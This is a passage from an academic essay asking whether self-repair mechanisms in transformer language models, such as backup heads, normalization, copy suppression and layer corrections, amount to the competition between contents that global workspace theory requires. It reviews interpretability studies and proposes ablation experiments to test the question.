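Dehaene and Naccache trace their theory back to the Stroop test, the starting point for the neuronal model that Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux published in 1998. In this test, a person sees a word such as "green" printed in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The word suggests one answer and the ink another, but the person can give only one. Competition in the theory has four features:

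1. The competitors are different contents, such as "green" and "red".
2. They inhibit each other, so each has more difficulty entering while the other is active.
3. The workspace amplifies the winner.
4. The winner becomes available to many processes, while the loser affects only specialised circuits and soon fades.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) lists similar requirements for ignition: a shared medium for broadcasting, competitive inhibition, recurrent activity that amplifies itself above a threshold, and limited capacity.

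Dehaene and Naccache also describe entry to the workspace as competitive: whether a content gets in should depend on whether others have already taken up the capacity, although contents may vary in strength once inside. A stimulus of the same strength may therefore enter when the workspace is free and fail to enter when it is occupied. A system that judged each content separately would treat the stimulus the same way in both cases.

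### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares the six mechanisms behind compensation with these features.

| Mechanism | Rival contents | Mutual inhibition | Winner amplified | Wide access as the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Mostly no: same name | No: earlier heads affect later ones | No | Not tested |
| Normalization | Any contents | Yes, but equal for all | No: ratios stay the same | No |
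| Erasure | Not established | No: one-way | No | Not tested |
| Copy suppression | Sometimes | No: one-way | No: weakens the leader | No |
| Counterweights | Mostly no | No: one-way | No: weakens the leader | Not tested |
| Adjacent-layer correction | Possibly | Not shown | Partly: strengthens some directions | Not tested |

Backup heads lack the first feature of competition. About half of them copy the right name much as the name movers do, so the two groups are alternative sources of the same content. A result from Ahmad and colleagues' *Every Ablation Is a Dose* supports this. The paper compares the direction in which the name movers write with the weights through which each of ten later heads reads the stream. The more closely that direction matched the weights that determine where a head attends, the more strongly the head tended to respond (rank correlation 0.82). The match with the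 weights that determine what a head copies showed no such relation. With only ten heads this is suggestive at best, but it fits a mechanism in which the name movers' output affects where a later head attends but not what it can copy.

In undamaged models, it is also common for several sets of components to be able to produce the same answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looked for the smallest sets that could produce a model's prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, the median set contained eight of the 46,080 neurons and single attention channels. For half of the predictions where the search succeeded, more than one set was sufficient. When Oskin ran the search from two different starting points, a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no member in common. Either set in such a pair could have produced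 the token alone, but this does not require the sets to inhibit each other.

Normalization does make the strength of each content in the stream depend on the others. Suppose the stream contains only two contents, in perpendicular directions and with strengths of 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If either content disappears, the other rises to 1. But rescaling divides both by the same number, so while both are present their ratio is still 3 to 4 and the stronger one gains no advantage. A later neuron could turn this into selection if the weaker content fell below the neuron's threshold, but the threshold would then cause the selection, rather than normalization.

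Copy suppression and counterweights weaken whichever token is ahead, whereas a winner-take-all process would strengthen the leader until no rivals remained. Weakening the leader can let a rival win, as when L10H7 lowers "love" and the model goes on to predict "war", and this may well improve the output. But L10H7 would lower "love" whether the runner-up was "war" or "peace", or there was no clear runner-up. Similarly, the suppression heads in the name task steer the name movers away from the repeated name with a signal that doesn't come from the other name.

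Counterweights are even less connected to any particular rival. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted the slopes separately for true and false statements, the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.83. A counterweight therefore typically opposes the verdict "true" on true statements and "false" on false ones, whereas a component representing rival content should favour the same verdict every time. The fitted lines for the two kinds of statement differ in height, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to information that reaches the component by other routes, so some counterweights may carry a little content of their own.

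In the true-or-false task, the relays most resemble the amplifier of the winner that workspace theory requires, because they support the verdict more when the earlier signal for it is stronger. But they don't compensate, because weakening that signal also weakens the relays, so they add to the damage.

Correction between neighbouring layers is the best candidate for competition, because the second layer treats different parts of the first layer's output differently. Patrawala and colleagues point out that the opposition comes mostly from the next layer, so only one layer can use a feature before it is removed. This resembles the brief, local wave of activity that a subliminal stimulus triggers in the brain.

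They also found two peaks in the similarities between neighbouring layers' outputs, one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. These peaks are not good evidence of ignition, though ignition can also produce two groups with few cases in between. Ignition concerns one stimulus that reaches the workspace on some trials and not on others, whereas these peaks combine different tokens and different pairs of layers.

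The measurements also do not show that one feature survives because another is cancelled. The second layer might check each feature against the context separately. Removing a feature that normally survives would distinguish these explanations. If the features compete, one that the layer usually cancels should then be more likely to survive.

### Can contents compete in a one-way computation?

Within a single forward pass, a component can affect only later ones, so a backup head in layer 11 can't inhibit a name mover head in layer 9. Inhibition between them therefore can't be mutual. Depth still selects among the heads that write the name, since the earliest head that can copy it does so and later ones contribute less. But this selection follows layer order regardless of what a content is or how strong it is, so it does not provide the selective attention that GWT-2 requires.

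A better reply is that contents are not tied to single components. Once early layers have written two contents into the stream, every later layer can read both and change both. Dehaene and Naccache mention that several researchers consider the successive layers of a transformer equivalent to a recurrent network, with depth in place of time. If $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two contents, a layer could apply the rule

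$$a' = a + 0.3a - 0.3b, \qquad b' = b + 0.3b - 0.3a.$$

Each content gains 30% of its own strength and loses 30% of its rival's. With invented starting values of 5 and 4, four such layers give:

| Layers applied | Content $a$ | Content $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

The total stays at 9, while the gap grows by 60% at every layer. A one-way computation can therefore include mutual inhibition and amplify the winner, provided successive layers apply similar rules. Nobody has shown that language models use such a rule, but the architecture allows it.

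Every step in the example is linear, yet the stronger content still increases its lead. The linear response of counterweights over the normal range is therefore compatible with competition, though not with a threshold inside that range. The more serious objection is that counterweights narrow the gap, whereas in the example a stronger lead causes later layers to widen it.

Generating text adds a real loop, because each token becomes input for the next pass. The step between passes has several of the listed features. Candidate tokens share a total probability of 1, the model selects only one, and every later position can attend to it. The loop also tends to make a selected token more likely to be selected again, because models tend to repeat words already in the text.

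Self-repair happens before the model chooses a token. When backup heads restore "Mary" after an ablation, they help keep it the most likely token, as the name mover heads normally do. Compensation can therefore affect which token the model chooses without being a competition between tokens.

Rahbar tried to measure ignition in models with and without recurrence. At every layer, Rahbar used a simple classifier to read a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, from the model's internal state. The ignition index measures how steeply the classifier's accuracy rises from layer to layer. It averaged 130 for ordinary transformers and 69 for Mamba, a type of model without attention. Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, scored 235 across repetitions and 111 across depth. These scores would fit the idea that recurrence sharpens the transition.

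However, the scores are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, a steepness of 130 means that most of the rise happens within about 0.03 of a layer, but the classifiers give only one measurement per layer. Stronger inputs did not produce steeper rises, contrary to Rahbar's prediction from workspace theory. The index also measures one property at a time, so even a sudden rise wouldn't show that one content had displaced another.

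### Rival writers and rival contents

An experimenter could separate the two kinds of competition by weakening one component that writes an answer while another component writes a different answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that components P and Q both write answer A, component R writes answer B, and the experimenter reduces P's output from 4 to 1. The scale factor is fixed at 1.

| Case | P writes A | Q writes A | R writes B | Total for A | Total for B |
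|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| P weakened, nothing responds | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| P weakened, redundancy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| P weakened, rival contents | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |

If P and Q are redundant, losing P's output causes Q to write more of A and doesn't affect R. If A and B compete, a weaker A inhibits B less, so R writes more of B. The stronger B then leaves Q with less of A to amplify.

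Rushing and Nanda's formula gives results of opposite sign in the two cases. In both, P's direct effect on A falls by 3. Under redundancy, A falls by only 1, so self-repair is 2. Under rivalry, A falls by 3.5, so self-repair is −0.5, which Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage. Competition between contents should therefore make damage to the leading answer worse, whereas self-repair reduces it. This is because the answer loses both its own support and its suppression of the rival when contents compete. A model could have both, with backups for A partly hiding the effect of the rivalry, but positive self-repair of A is not by itself evidence that contents compete.

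An experimenter has to record A and B separately, preferably inside the model as well as at the output. Checking which answer the model gives isn't enough, because in the second row B wins although no component has changed its contribution to B. The margin between the two answers isn't enough either. In that row it is 2 − 3 = −1, but if Q had risen to 1.5 and R to 3.5, it would also be 2.5 − 3.5 = −1.

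Normalization could also raise B, because weakening P may reduce the norm of the residual stream, so that every other content is scaled up. The experimenter could check for this by recording an unrelated answer C. Rescaling would raise B and C by the same proportion, whereas competition would raise B in particular. The experimenter could then restore A by adding it to the stream in some other way, to test whether B responds to A itself or only to P. If A and B compete, B should fall again. Strengthening B should also lower A; otherwise, the inhibition runs in only one direction.

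### The closest published experiments

No published study of self-repair makes this comparison in full. The version of the name task in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* has some of the parts needed: two possible answers, a group of heads that writes one of them, and a graded intervention. But the intervention replaces "Mary" with "John" in the name movers' output, so it removes A and adds B at the same time. The study also measures contributions to the margin between the names, which doesn't distinguish a fall in one from a rise in the other. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output without adding another name, but they also measured the margin.

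Better evidence of displacement comes from two J-space experiments, one using lists that changed category and one combining arithmetic with holding a concept in mind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for access but can't tell whether it resembles the sharp competition of ignition in the brain. In both experiments, the text or the instructions introduced the second content, and neither experiment weakened a component that writes the first content to see whether the second would become stronger.

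In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), the independent researcher Harshavardhan looked for rival contents directly in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into features. Two features counted as rivals if their activity was negatively correlated, so that one tended to be active on questions where the other was not. These correlations were stronger on questions about which the model was uncertain, but only at two of the 13 layers tested. Pushing the model's state from one rival feature towards the other changed 20% of its outputs, while pushing it in a random direction changed 14%.

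These correlations could arise without inhibition. A feature for Paris and a feature for Rome may alternate because some questions are about Paris and others about Rome. One of the two layers was layer 0, which Harshavardhan describes as coming before any attention or MLP. If so, no component could have suppressed anything there. The steering experiment shows that the directions affect the output somewhat, but it didn't measure whether raising one feature lowered the other.

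*The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) follows sets of competing tokens through the layers of undamaged models. The sets shrink with depth, though new tokens enter as others leave. They may shrink because the leading token suppresses the others, but they would also shrink if the residual stream moved closer to one answer and so further from the rest.

Oskin's study separates these possibilities best because it tests whether the losing token gets pushed down. For each of six models, Oskin collected 100 pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each prediction could serve as the loser at the other position. Where a token lost, its main promoters still gave it about half to three quarters of the push they gave it where it won. Its total push remained positive in at least 95% of pairs. The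 winner was ahead because its own promoters were more active, and the loser was pushed down no more than any other token.

Oskin then removed eight of the components that promoted the winner, which changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs. Removing eight of the components that pushed hardest against the loser made the loser win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and would have helped any other token as much. If the winner had suppressed the loser through dedicated inhibition, removing those components should have helped the loser more than other tokens. In these pairs, the answers seem to accumulate support in parallel, and the one with more support wins.

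This is the most direct evidence against rivalry between contents, but it covers only some of the ways one content could suppress another, because Oskin measures only direct effects. If the winning content stopped a middle layer from retrieving the losing one, no component would need to suppress the losing content directly, and the components that promote it would only be less active. Those components were less active where the token lost, but Oskin's comparison doesn't show whether that was because the earlier text supported the token less or because the winning content inhibited them.
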